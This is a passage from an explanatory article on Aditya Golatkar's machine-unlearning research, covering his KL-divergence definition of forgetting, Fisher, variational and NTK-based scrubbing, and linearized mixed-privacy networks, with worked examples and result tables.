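# Aditya Golatkar's research on selective forgetting and machine unlearning in deep networks

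## Golatkar's career and his definition of forgetting

Aditya Golatkar is a computer scientist who works on selective forgetting, which most researchers now call machine unlearning. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training data had never been used. He studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay from 2014 to 2018, then entered a master's program in the same subject at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to his web page, he began working in Stefano Soatto's Vision Lab there in January 2019. He received his PhD in computer science in 2023 with Soatto as committee chair, and his dissertation, *Unlearning and Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), brings together six of his papers. He also interned at Amazon every year from 2019 to 2022, the last three times at AWS AI Labs, a research group in the company's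 cloud division. Soatto is an AWS vice president and a UCLA professor on leave, according to the *Alumnus Profile* in Caltech's ENGenuity. Golatkar joined AWS after his doctorate. The 2026 conference version of *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how long reasoning models should run, lists him at AWS Agentic AI. His 2024 and 2025 papers in the index ML Anthology include work on memory in state-space models, a kind of sequence model that carries a running summary of its input.

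### Why deleting the data is not enough

Deleting a photograph from a company's disk does not change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates which change to the weights would reduce the error on a handful of examples, then makes a small part of that change. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the photograph influences every later step, and an engineer cannot remove that influence by cutting out one part of the weights.

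People may have a legal right to have their data removed, and Golatkar cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and privacy laws in California and Canada. The sure way to comply is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set, meaning all the data that stays. The forget set, the data to be removed, then has no influence on the new model. But this requires a full training run for every request and access to all the remaining data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) calls this approach exact unlearning and classifies Golatkar's work as approximate unlearning, which is faster but somewhat inaccurate.

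Approximate forgetting methods need a standard for telling good approximations from bad ones. Most of Golatkar's early contribution was to provide that standard.

### The definition

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, a paper that appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, start from the fact that training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed, so a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ gives rise to a whole distribution of possible weights $w$. Scrubbing, their word for altering trained weights to remove information, is a function $S$ that someone applies to $w$. A readout function $f$ is any measurement of the model that could reveal whether training used the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$. With $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the retain set, $S$ is optimal for the readout $f$ if there is some other function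 $S_0$, which does not depend on $\mathcal{D}_f$, such that

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid\mathcal{D})\;\|\;P(f(S_0(w))\mid\mathcal{D}_r)\big)=0.$$

One network is trained on all the data and then scrubbed. Another is trained only on the retain set, and $S_0$ is then applied to its weights. Over many random seeds, the same measurement taken on each network must have the same distribution. $S_0$ can leave the retrained weights unchanged or add the same kind of random noise that scrubbing adds.

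KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how much likelier each outcome is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a readout tests whether a model's confidence on one photograph exceeds some threshold, and 90% of scrubbed models pass but only 50% of retrained ones do. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats, which gives an attacker only a weak hint.

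One can estimate the distributions directly for a very small model. Golatkar and colleagues did this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, which they trained 100 times with different seeds. The task was to forget one of the two clusters of points that made up a class. The divergence between the weights with and without the cluster was 103.16 nats before scrubbing and 0.72 afterwards. An attacker who began undecided could typically reach odds of around $10^{45}$ to one on the right answer at 103 nats, and about two to one at 0.72 nats. A deep network has far too many weights for a direct estimate, so the method has to rely on an upper bound there.

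$S_0$ must not depend on the forget set, because otherwise the definition could be satisfied without removing any information. For example, $S$ could do nothing while $S_0$ ignored the weights it received and trained a new model on the full dataset. Both sides would then have the same distribution, and the divergence would be zero. Even with this condition, the divergence can be made zero by replacing every model's weights with the same constant, but this erases everything else the model learned along with the forget set. Golatkar and his coauthors therefore minimize the loss on the retain set plus $\lambda$ times the divergence, where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for forgetting.

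So far the definition concerns one readout, but a defender cannot know which one an attacker will choose. A short lemma addresses this by showing that, for any $f$, the divergence between the readouts is at most the divergence between the distributions of the weights. This holds because a readout can only group together weight settings that give the same measured value, which can hide a difference between two distributions but cannot create one. If the weight distributions diverge by at most 0.72 nats, so do the results of any test an attacker could run on the weights. The divergence between the weight distributions, averaged over possible forget sets, also limits how much information a readout carries about any attribute of the forgotten data.

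Only the additional information counts. If the training set consists of faces, anyone can guess that the forgotten pictures show two eyes, and scrubbing cannot prevent that.

The lemma covers white-box access, in which the attacker holds the weights. Many real attackers have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs, perhaps through a web service, and see the outputs. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) show that an attacker can recover from the outputs at most the information they hold about the forget set, which is at most the information about it in the scrubbed weights. The weights can hold much more of this information than the outputs, because many settings of a large network's weights produce the same outputs, and the exact setting may reveal something about the forget set even where the outputs do not. Protecting against white-box attacks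 is therefore safer, but it may demand too much. *Eternal Sunshine* notes this drawback, since its measure allows for an attacker who can simulate every possible training run. It suggests, as a promising direction, restricting the definition to readouts that a realistic attacker could compute.

### Readouts, hiding and the Streisand effect

Golatkar and colleagues evaluated a scrubbed model by comparing it with a retrained model on several measures. They measured the error on the forget set, on the retain set and on a test set of new images. They also measured relearn time, the number of further passes through the data that a scrubbed model needs before its loss on the forget set falls below a threshold. A short relearn time suggests that information remained. Another measure was how the model's confidence varies over the forget set. Networks tend to be overconfident on images they were trained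 on, so unusually high confidence is a sign that an image was in the training data. *Forgetting Outside the Box* added a membership attack, a small program that uses the network's output to guess whether an image was in the training data.

Error rates alone can be misleading. The table shows results in percent from *Eternal Sunshine* for a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was a whole class in one experiment and a hundred images from that class in the other.

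| Model | Forget error, whole class | Test error, whole class | Forget error, 100 images | Test error, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Retrained (the target) | 100 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 14.6 |
| Further training on the retain set | 10.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Training to raise the loss on the forget set | 100 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Training with random labels on the forget set | 88.1 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
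| Hiding the class in the output | 100 | 21.0 | 100 | 21.0 |

Hiding means removing the forgotten class from the network's last layer, so the network can no longer give that answer. On the whole class, hiding matches the retrained model almost exactly. But the layers below are unchanged and keep all the features formed by training on the class, and when the authors trained the network on the class again, it quickly recovered its old performance. The networks in the other three rows below the target did too. An outsider who sees only outputs might never notice the difference, but anyone with the weights could restore the class with little further training. *Forgetting Outside the Box* states that changing the outputs alone is "not proper forgetting".

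In the columns for a hundred images, the retrained model gets only 19.3% of the forgotten images wrong, because it has learned their class from the other pictures in it. A model that got all hundred wrong would not behave like one that had never trained on them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) keeps this part of the definition, stating that if the retrained model classifies an example correctly, the unlearned one should too.

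Excessive forgetting can also reveal which data was removed. After training with random labels, the network's outputs were close to uniform guessing for nearly all images in the forget set, whereas a retrained model's confidence varies widely on images it has never processed. An attacker who plotted the confidences would see the forgotten images as a spike, and could learn more about which images were meant to be forgotten than from the untouched model. Golatkar and his coauthors call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

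### Differential privacy

The definition borrows from differential privacy, an older guarantee that a model's builder has to secure during training. In the usual form, which *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) sets beside unlearning, a training algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and for any set $T$ of outcomes,

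$$\Pr[M(D)\in T]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in T]+\delta.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, differential privacy ensures that including one person's data makes no outcome more than about 10.5% more likely. This guarantee covers everyone in the dataset, even before anyone requests deletion. Selective forgetting covers only the examples in the forget set, and it applies after training, only to the scrubbed weights. Golatkar and colleagues therefore describe their condition as a generalized and weaker form of differential privacy. It lets developers train the network in the ordinary way, whereas differentially private training often makes a deep network much less accurate. If that loss of accuracy were acceptable, there would be little left to forget. Golatkar later worked on differentially private training too, with a method called AdaMix.

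The two also measure closeness differently. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any set of outcomes can differ, while the KL divergence is an average, so a low but nonzero value still allows a rare outcome that reveals a lot. Much of the later literature has adopted the stricter form and requires unlearned and retrained models to be $(\epsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable, as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) does. *Position* (2026), which objects to loose use of the term "machine unlearning" for language models, treats several measures of distance as reasonable if the comparison is with retraining on the retain set. By that standard, Golatkar's definition could use a measure other than KL divergence as long as it kept retraining as the baseline.

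Two 2026 papers criticize the use of retraining as the baseline for forgetting. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* shows that for some tasks, any definition that perfect retraining satisfies will let an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data. Golatkar's definition is one of these, since retraining brings his divergence to zero. It therefore offers no guarantee to people whose data remains, only to those whose data is removed. Differential privacy with strong enough settings would protect both groups. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* goes further and questions whether imitating a retrained model should be the goal.

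### Critical periods in training

Golatkar's definition compares two training runs, one with the forget set and one without. The distance between where the runs end affects how hard it is to get from one result to the other, and that distance depends on how sensitive training is to small changes. His first paper with Achille and Soatto is relevant to that sensitivity, although it does not mention forgetting.

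In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto asked when during training regularization has its effect. Regularization is any measure that helps a network perform well on new data, not only on its training data. They studied weight decay, which adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights, and data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. On the classical account, a penalty helps because it changes the loss and therefore the point where training settles. If this were the only reason, the penalty would need to be on only at the end of training.

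Golatkar and his coauthors trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Runs lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data, with some 50 epochs longer, and the researchers switched regularization on or off at different times. Stopping it after about 100 epochs did not measurably raise the test error on CIFAR-10, which stayed near 5%, as with regularization throughout. Leaving weight decay off for the first 50 epochs and then applying it for the rest of training raised the error to 7%. They also tried applying weight decay only during a single 50-epoch window. Accuracy rose by 1.92% when the window opened at the start of training, by 1.39% when it opened at epoch 25, and by only 0.24% when it opened at epoch 50. Data augmentation had roughly the same effect wherever the window fell.

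The weights kept moving after each switch but accuracy did not improve, so a stuck network does not explain why late regularization fails. Golatkar and his coauthors also tracked the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Its peak early in training correlated strongly with final test accuracy (0.92), while its final value correlated only weakly (0.29). They concluded that there is a critical period, a biological term for a time early in life when a temporary deficit can do permanent damage. Early training steers the network into a region of many similar solutions, and which of them it then reaches hardly matters for accuracy.

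This matters for forgetting because, if a small early change can send training into a different region, a network trained without a few images may end up with weights far from the original's, even when the two are equally accurate. No small correction would then turn one into the other. The evidence for this is indirect, since the 2019 experiments varied the regularizer and not the dataset. Still, Golatkar and colleagues acted on it by starting their deep-network experiments from pretrained networks. For instance, they trained on CIFAR-100 before training on the CIFAR-10 images, some of which they would later remove. The runs with and without the removed images then share a starting point and have less time to drift apart. Golatkar later hypothesized that pretraining carries a network past its critical period, after which a simple approximation can predict how it will respond to a change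 in the data. The limitation is that the forget set must not overlap with the pretraining data, because the method guarantees nothing about what the network learned from that data.

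## Removing data from a network that is already trained

Golatkar's two 2020 papers alter the weights of a network after training has ended. Both work with the trade-off between accuracy and forgetting described above, which Golatkar and colleagues call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{S(w)}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}_r}(w)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid\mathcal{D})\;\|\;P(S_0(w)\mid\mathcal{D}_r)\big).$$

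The first term is the average loss on the retain set after scrubbing, and the second penalizes any remaining difference from retrained models. For deep networks, *Eternal Sunshine* replaces the second term with an upper bound based on pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair use the same random seed $\epsilon$. Training on all the data gives weights $w$, and training on the retain set alone gives $w'$. Scrubbing moves $w$ to a new point $h(w)$ and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that sets how strong the noise is in each direction. If $w'$ receives the same kind of noise, the divergence is at most

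$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[(h(w)-w')^T\Sigma^{-1}(h(w)-w')\big].$$

This is the squared gap between the two sets of weights, measured relative to the noise. A developer can shrink it by moving the weights closer to $w'$, adding more noise in the direction of the gap, or both.

### The Newton step

Suppose the loss is quadratic, so that its graph is a bowl. The gradient $\nabla L_{\mathcal{D}_r}(w)$ gives the slope of the retain loss at the current weights. The Hessian $B$, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature, meaning how fast that slope changes in each direction. Slope divided by curvature is the distance to the bottom of the bowl, so the Newton step

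$$h(w)=w-B^{-1}\nabla L_{\mathcal{D}_r}(w)$$

lands exactly where training on the retain set would have ended. Golatkar and colleagues also derived a longer formula for training that stopped early. It rewinds the run to its starting weights and replays it on the retain set alone. They needed it for the logistic regression that reached 0.72 nats, because that training stopped after ten epochs, before it had converged.

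The step is easy to follow in a model with one weight, $w$. Let the data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let each point $x$ contribute a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$. Training ends at the mean, $w=4$. To forget the 10, the developer computes the slope of the loss on the retained points at $w=4$, which is $3+2+1=6$, and its curvature, which is 1 per point, or 3 in total. The step moves $w$ to $4-6/3=2$, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

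The developer could have found this without the retained points. All the slopes sum to zero at the minimum of the full loss, and the slope from the 10 is $-6$, so the retain slope must be $6$. If the developer saved the full curvature of 4 when training ended, subtracting the 10's share leaves 3. This is useful because a company may no longer have the rest of its training data when a deletion request arrives.

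Real losses are not quadratic, and training moves in discrete jumps, so the step usually lands near $w'$ and not exactly on it. Adding noise makes the two sets of weights harder to tell apart. Without noise, even a tiny gap makes the bound infinite, because for a given seed an attacker could distinguish them with certainty.

Noise can also be enough without the Newton step, but it leaves a higher retain loss. If $w$ stays at 4 in the example and noise of variance $v$ is added to both models, the gap between them is 2 and the divergence is $2^2/(2v)$. Reducing the divergence to 0.5 nats takes a variance of 4. With a curvature of 3, this adds $\frac{1}{2}\cdot3\cdot4=6$ to the expected retain loss. The retain loss was already 7 at $w=4$, so it rises to 13 with noise alone, compared with 1 after the Newton step.

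With many weights, the developer can also choose how much noise to add in each direction. If the error left by the step is about equally large in all directions, with variance $\sigma_h^2$, the covariance that minimizes the Forgetting Lagrangian is $\Sigma=\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_h^2}\,B^{-1/2}$. This adds more noise in directions where the retain loss is flatter. Researchers still study the combination of a step and noise for simpler models. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) analyzes one Newton step followed by Gaussian noise, in a form that Sekhari and colleagues proposed in 2021.

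### Fisher and variational forgetting

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) still calls storing and inverting a large Hessian impractical. The Hessian of a deep network can also have negative curvature in some directions, where a Newton step may increase the loss. Golatkar and colleagues therefore replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$, the measure of curvature from their 2019 paper. $F$ is built from products of gradients, and the curvature it gives is never negative. $F$ is just as large as the Hessian, so they kept only its diagonal, which has one number per weight.

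The diagonal turned out to be too crude for a Newton step but good enough for shaping noise. They dropped the step, left the weights where they were, and added noise computed on the retain set:

$$S(w)=w+(\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}F^{-1/4}n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

They call this Fisher forgetting. In their experiments, scaling the noise by $F^{-1/2}$ worked better than the $F^{-1/4}$ scaling from the theory. With $F^{-1/2}$, a weight with 100 times the Fisher information of another receives a tenth of the noise. The noise therefore scrambles weights that mattered only for the forget set and leaves weights that matter for the retained data nearly intact.

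They illustrated this with two networks for recognizing handwritten digits, trained from the same seed with and without images of the digit 5. Some filters, which are small pattern detectors, had specialized in 5s and differed between the two networks, while others were the same in both. The noise destroyed a filter for 5s but left intact one used for other digits.

Variational forgetting, the second version, finds the noise by optimization. It minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)}[L_{\mathcal{D}_r}(w+n)]-\lambda\log|\Sigma|$, where the first term penalizes noise that raises the loss on the retained data and the second favors noise in every direction. Because it averages the loss over a neighborhood of the weights, it works better on an irregular loss surface, where gradients at a single point can be misleading.

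Without a step, both versions depend on $w$ and $w'$ being close from the start. Golatkar and colleagues found some support for this after pretraining, where the retain loss was almost flat along the straight line from the original weights to the retrained ones.

### Results of adding noise

The experiments used two image classifiers, a small All-CNN and a reduced ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, which the team assembled from the faces of ten celebrities. The team first trained the networks on CIFAR-100 or on the faces of a hundred other celebrities. The table gives errors in percent, averaged over three seeds, after forgetting a hundred images from one class.

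| Data and network | Model | Forget error | Retain error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | Retrained | 19.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| | Fisher | 23.3 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| | Variational | 6.3 | 8.8 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Retrained | 25.2 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| | Fisher | 16.0 | 7.6 | 21.9 |
| | Variational | 13.3 | 9.8 | 23.1 |
| Lacuna-10, All-CNN | Retrained | 15.3 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| | Fisher | 8.0 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
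| | Variational | 8.0 | 4.8 | 13.7 |
| Lacuna-10, ResNet | Retrained | 29.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| | Fisher | 17.7 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| | Variational | 3.0 | 11.7 | 28.2 |

Fisher forgetting comes close to the target on CIFAR-10 with the All-CNN, with a forget error of 23.3% against a target of 19.3%. But it raises the test error from 14.4% to 19.8%, while retraining would have raised it by only 0.2 points. In the other three settings, the scrubbed networks still correctly classify more of the forgotten images than a retrained network does. The variational results are worse. On Lacuna-10 with the ResNet, the scrubbed network misclassifies 3.0% of the forgotten images and 11.7% of the retained ones, so the noise reduced accuracy more on the images where it was meant to preserve it.

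Both versions did better at forgetting a whole class. Their forget error reached 100%, as it does with retraining, and on CIFAR-10 with the All-CNN their test errors were 23.7% and 22.8%, compared with 21.1% for the retrained network. However, just hiding the class also gives a forget error of 100%, so error rates do not show whether the noise removed anything.

Relearn time is more informative here. Networks scrubbed with either kind of noise took longer to relearn the forgotten images than the simple baselines, and their times were closer to a retrained network's. This favors noise over the baselines, but general damage to a network may also slow relearning, and the retain errors in the table suggest some damage.

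### How much the information bound can tell

The methods also come with a computed upper bound on the information an attacker could still get from the scrubbed weights. For Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10 with the All-CNN, the bound was 33,400 nats for forgetting a hundred images and 458,000 nats for forgetting the whole class. The smaller figure is roughly the uncompressed size of two CIFAR-10 images. Stating which of a hundred images were in the training data takes at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, so the bound cannot rule out an attacker who identifies every forgotten image.

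The upper limit of 33,400 nats is also not evidence that such an attack would work, since the actual leak could be 30,000 nats or 0.3. The bound compares runs seed by seed, so it includes differences that an attacker who does not know the seed might be unable to use, and it adds them up over all the weights. The direct estimate of 0.72 nats for the logistic regression avoids this problem.

The theory behind the bound requires an average over many seeds, but the experiments used one. Computing the bound also requires the retrained network's weights, so a company that scrubs its model to avoid retraining cannot compute it. Researchers can still use the bound to compare methods and to see, for example, that stronger noise lowers the bound and raises the test error, or that the bound grows with the size of the forget set.

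### Linearizing the network

Fisher forgetting needs a lot of noise because it does not move the weights. *Forgetting Outside the Box* brings the shift back and computes it in a different way. When training starts from a pretrained network, the weights tend to stay close to their starting values $w_0$. Over such a short distance, a first-order approximation may describe the network's output $f$ well enough:

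$$f^{\mathrm{lin}}_w(x)=f_0(x)+\nabla f_0(x)\,(w-w_0).$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the pretrained network's output for the input $x$, and $\nabla f_0(x)$ measures how much each weight affects that output. The approximation is linear in the weights, so training it with a squared-error loss is a linear regression. The final weights have an exact formula, both with and without the forget set, and the shift is the difference between the two sets of weights.

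When the approximation makes the loss quadratic, the Newton step works if there are more examples than weights, but deep networks usually have far more weights than examples. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights that start at zero. The retained example has gradient $(1,0)$ and label 1, and the example to forget has gradient $(1,2)$ and label 3. Training on both gives the weights $(1,1)$, which fit both labels exactly. Training on the retained example alone changes only the first weight and gives $(1,0)$.

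The weights $(1,1)$ already fit the retained example, so the gradient of the retain loss is zero and provides no update for a Newton step. The second weight has no effect on that example, so the Hessian has zero curvature in that direction and cannot be inverted. Many weights fit the retained data equally well, and the Hessian does not determine which of them training would have reached.

*On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) later reported the same obstacle in real networks. The Hessians of trained networks typically have many zero eigenvalues, meaning flat directions. A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) uses damping to keep the calculation stable, typically with a constant of 0.01. Damping alone would not help in the two-weight example, because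 the gradient would still be zero.

Golatkar and colleagues solve the problem with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix $\Theta$ that compares examples with each other instead of comparing weights. Each entry is the inner product of two examples' gradients, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output for the other. With the subscripts $r$ and $f$ for retained and forgotten examples, the shift is

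$$h(w)=w+P\,\nabla f_0(\mathcal{D}_f)^T M V.$$

- $\nabla f_0(\mathcal{D}_f)^T$ holds the gradients of the examples to forget. These are the directions in which those examples pulled the weights.
- $P$ removes the part of each direction that would also change the outputs for retained examples. In the two-weight case it turns $(1,2)$ into $(0,2)$.
- $M=[\Theta_{ff}-\Theta_{rf}^T\Theta_{rr}^{-1}\Theta_{rf}]^{-1}$ corrects for the length of what is left and for overlap among the forgotten examples. In the two-weight case it is $1/(5-1)=1/4$.
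- $V$ is the change in output that forgetting should cause. It equals the prediction that a model trained only on the retained data would make for each forgotten example, minus that example's label. In the two-weight case it is $1-3=-2$.

The product is $(0,2)\cdot\frac{1}{4}\cdot(-2)=(0,-1)$. Adding it to the weights $(1,1)$ gives $(1,0)$, the same result as retraining. The formula for $V$ printed in the paper has one sign reversed, so it would give 4 here instead of $-2$ and move the weights in the wrong direction.

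After the shift, the method adds noise with covariance $\lambda F^{-1}$ to mask errors in the approximation. The linear approximation gave roughly the right direction but usually too short a shift, so Golatkar and colleagues lengthened it with a geometric correction. They also changed weight decay to pull the weights toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero, which keeps the weights in the region where the approximation holds.

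Later work uses the idea behind $P$ without the exact formula. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) argue that when a model fits its data perfectly, minimizing the retain loss is not an adequate definition of unlearning, because the original model may already be a minimum. They instead look for the simplest model that fits the retained data, searching among changes orthogonal to the retained examples' gradients.

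### What an attacker can learn from outputs

The same paper gives a black-box bound, for an attacker who sees only outputs. Let $\Delta f$ be the difference between the outputs of the scrubbed and the retrained network on the attacker's queries, $J$ the gradient of those outputs, and $\Sigma_0$ the covariance of the noise. The main term of the bound is

$$\Delta f^T\,(J\Sigma_0J^T)^{-1}\,\Delta f.$$

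The white-box bound has the same form but uses the difference between the weights, so it adds up millions of terms, while the black-box bound has only one term for each output in the queries. Many differences between weights also don't affect the outputs. In the two-weight example, an attacker who sends the retained example gets the answer 1 both before and after scrubbing, although the second weight has changed. In the charts of Golatkar and colleagues, the bound ranges from roughly 100 to 10,000 nats for the weights and from roughly 0.1 to 10 nats for one query, at similar test errors.

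The lower figure depends on the query. Queries with forgotten images revealed more than queries with retained or new ones. An attacker could also look for inputs with a very small $J$. Noise in the weights affects the output through $J$, so it barely changes the output for these inputs, and even a slight difference in output reveals a lot. The bound also grows with the number of queries. Golatkar and colleagues left open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could recover all the weights, in which case black-box access would be no safer than white-box access.

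### Results and cost of the NTK method

The test used a small training set of 500 images, 100 from each of five classes, and the task was to forget 25 images from one class. Golatkar and colleagues ran it three times per setting, with an All-CNN and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10. They also ran experiments on a third image set, TinyImageNet.

Fisher forgetting reached the same level of forgetting only by damaging the network, which then had high errors on both the retain set and the test set. The NTK method moves the weights before adding noise, so it needed much less noise. In the paper's charts, it stayed within the range of the retrained networks on the error measures, the relearn time and the membership attack. The attack result for Fisher forgetting fell outside that range, which may indicate a Streisand effect. Golatkar and colleagues also checked the direction of the shift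 by evaluating networks along the line from the original weights to the scrubbed ones. Along this line, the outputs on the forget set moved steadily closer to the retrained network's and were closest at the scrubbed weights, while the outputs on the retain set hardly changed. This is better evidence than the relearn times in *Eternal Sunshine*, because a generally damaged network would not show that pattern.

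The obstacle is the memory and time needed to compute $P$. Computed directly, it takes memory proportional to the square of the product of the number of retained examples and the number of classes, and time proportional to that figure multiplied by the number of weights. With 475 retained images and five classes, the kernel has about 5.6 million entries. For all 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, a small dataset, it would have 250 billion, which is about a terabyte at ordinary precision. Golatkar and colleagues wrote that the method was not yet scalable to production and suggested computing $P$ piece by piece. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) still describes projecting away from the gradients of an entire retain set as very demanding, and its method, OrthoGrad, uses a small sample of retained data instead.

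In his dissertation, Golatkar wrote that the approximation works well on small image datasets but becomes less accurate and needs more computation on larger ones. He concluded that removing information directly from a highly nonlinear network without approximation "still remains an unsolved problem at large". He next trained a linearized network from the start, instead of approximating a nonlinear one after training.

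## Models prepared in advance for the removal of data

The 2020 methods had to estimate how a nonlinear network would have trained without the forget set. In *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (CVPR 2021), Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained a model for which that question has an exact answer, but the developer has to decide before training which data people might later withdraw.

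### Core weights and user weights

The developer divides the data in two. Core data will never be withdrawn. It could be ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. User data is everything that someone might ask to remove. An ordinary deep network learns from the core data alone, and its weights $w_c$ then stay fixed. The user data affects only a second set of weights, $w_u$, which enter through the first-order approximation from the previous section:

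$$f(x)=f_{w_c}(x)+\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\cdot w_u.$$

In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, this formula only approximated the trained network. Here it is the model itself, both in training and in use, so there is no approximation error. The user weights minimize a squared error with a penalty on large weights,

$$L(w_u)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{(x,y)}\|f(x)-y\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w_u\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of user examples and $y$ is a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Because the output is linear in $w_u$, this loss is quadratic, so the Newton step is exact.

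The penalty also fixes the Newton step for models with more weights than examples. In the earlier two-weight example, the slope and curvature were both zero for the second weight. With the penalty, they are $\mu w_2$ and $\mu$, so the step subtracts $w_2$ and sets the weight to zero, as retraining would.

### Forgetting without the Hessian

The Hessian $H$ is still too large to store. Golatkar and colleagues avoid it by treating the Newton step as the solution to another minimization problem. With $g$ for the gradient of the retain loss at the current user weights, they minimize

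$$\hat L(v)=\tfrac12 v^THv-g^Tv.$$

The slope of this function is $Hv-g$, which is zero only at $v=H^{-1}g$, the step they need. The term with $H$ can be computed without writing out the matrix, because

$$v^THv=\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_r}\|\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,v\|^2+\mu\|v\|^2,$$

where $n_r$ is the number of retained examples. Each product $\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,v$ is the change in the output for $x$ if the user weights moved by $v$. A modified pass through the network gives this product at about twice the cost of an ordinary pass, so gradient descent on small batches can find $v$.

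The gradient $g$ comes from one full pass over the retained data, and only the curvature term uses batches. Estimating both from batches would amount to further training on the retained data. In a comparison with the same number of steps, such training left more information in the weights and gave a higher test error.

Gradient descent stops before it reaches the exact minimum, so the method adds Gaussian noise to the user weights to mask the remaining error. A theorem gives an upper bound on the information left about all the forgotten data after a series of removal requests of equal size. More noise and more descent steps lower the bound, down to a floor that depends on the batch size. The bound rises with the number of weights and the share of the data removed in each request.

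This guarantee assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction, so it has a single minimum. Each descent step multiplies the bound on the squared error by $1-\mu^2/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature. If $\mu$ were 0.0005 and $\beta$ were 1, each step would shrink the bound by only one part in four million. Descent usually converges much faster than this worst case, so the measured results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

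### The test on ResNet-50

The experiments used ResNet-50, a deeper network than the ResNet-18 in the earlier tests, pretrained on ImageNet. On six image datasets, Golatkar and colleagues removed 10% of the training data in ten successive requests of 1% each. They found that each request needed two to three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, which makes forgetting 16 to 25 times faster. But their settings list three passes for three of the datasets and four for the others, and four passes would make forgetting 12.5 times faster.

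The scrubbed models matched retrained ones on error rates, relearn time, the distance between outputs and the success of a membership attack. Models scrubbed with Fisher noise did not, and they differed most clearly in relearn time, which depends on the weights themselves.

The linearized network was also about as accurate as a fine-tuned nonlinear one, but the conditions were favorable. The team linearized only the final layers. For the bird and aircraft datasets, they treated a random 30% of the training images as core data, assuming nobody would withdraw them. They also used a penalty of 0.00001 in the accuracy comparison but 0.0005 or 0.001 in the forgetting tests. A stronger penalty makes forgetting easier and can reduce accuracy, so the best accuracy and forgetting figures come from models trained with different penalties.

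Removing all the user data at once is much simpler, because setting $w_u$ to zero leaves the core network, which never learned from that data. This needs no noise and would be exact even without convexity. Like the 2020 methods, the method does not cover the pretraining data. If someone whose image is in the core data asks for removal, the developer has to retrain the core network and then the user weights that depend on it. Later work applies the same kind of separation to capabilities instead of data.

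### Making linearized networks accurate

Linearized networks used to be too inaccurate for this purpose. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF*, which stands for linear-quadratic fine-tuning, compared several versions with ordinary fine-tuning on ten image datasets. The median increase in error was 47% for an earlier linearization method and 12% for theirs. They made three changes, all of them already known from other work:

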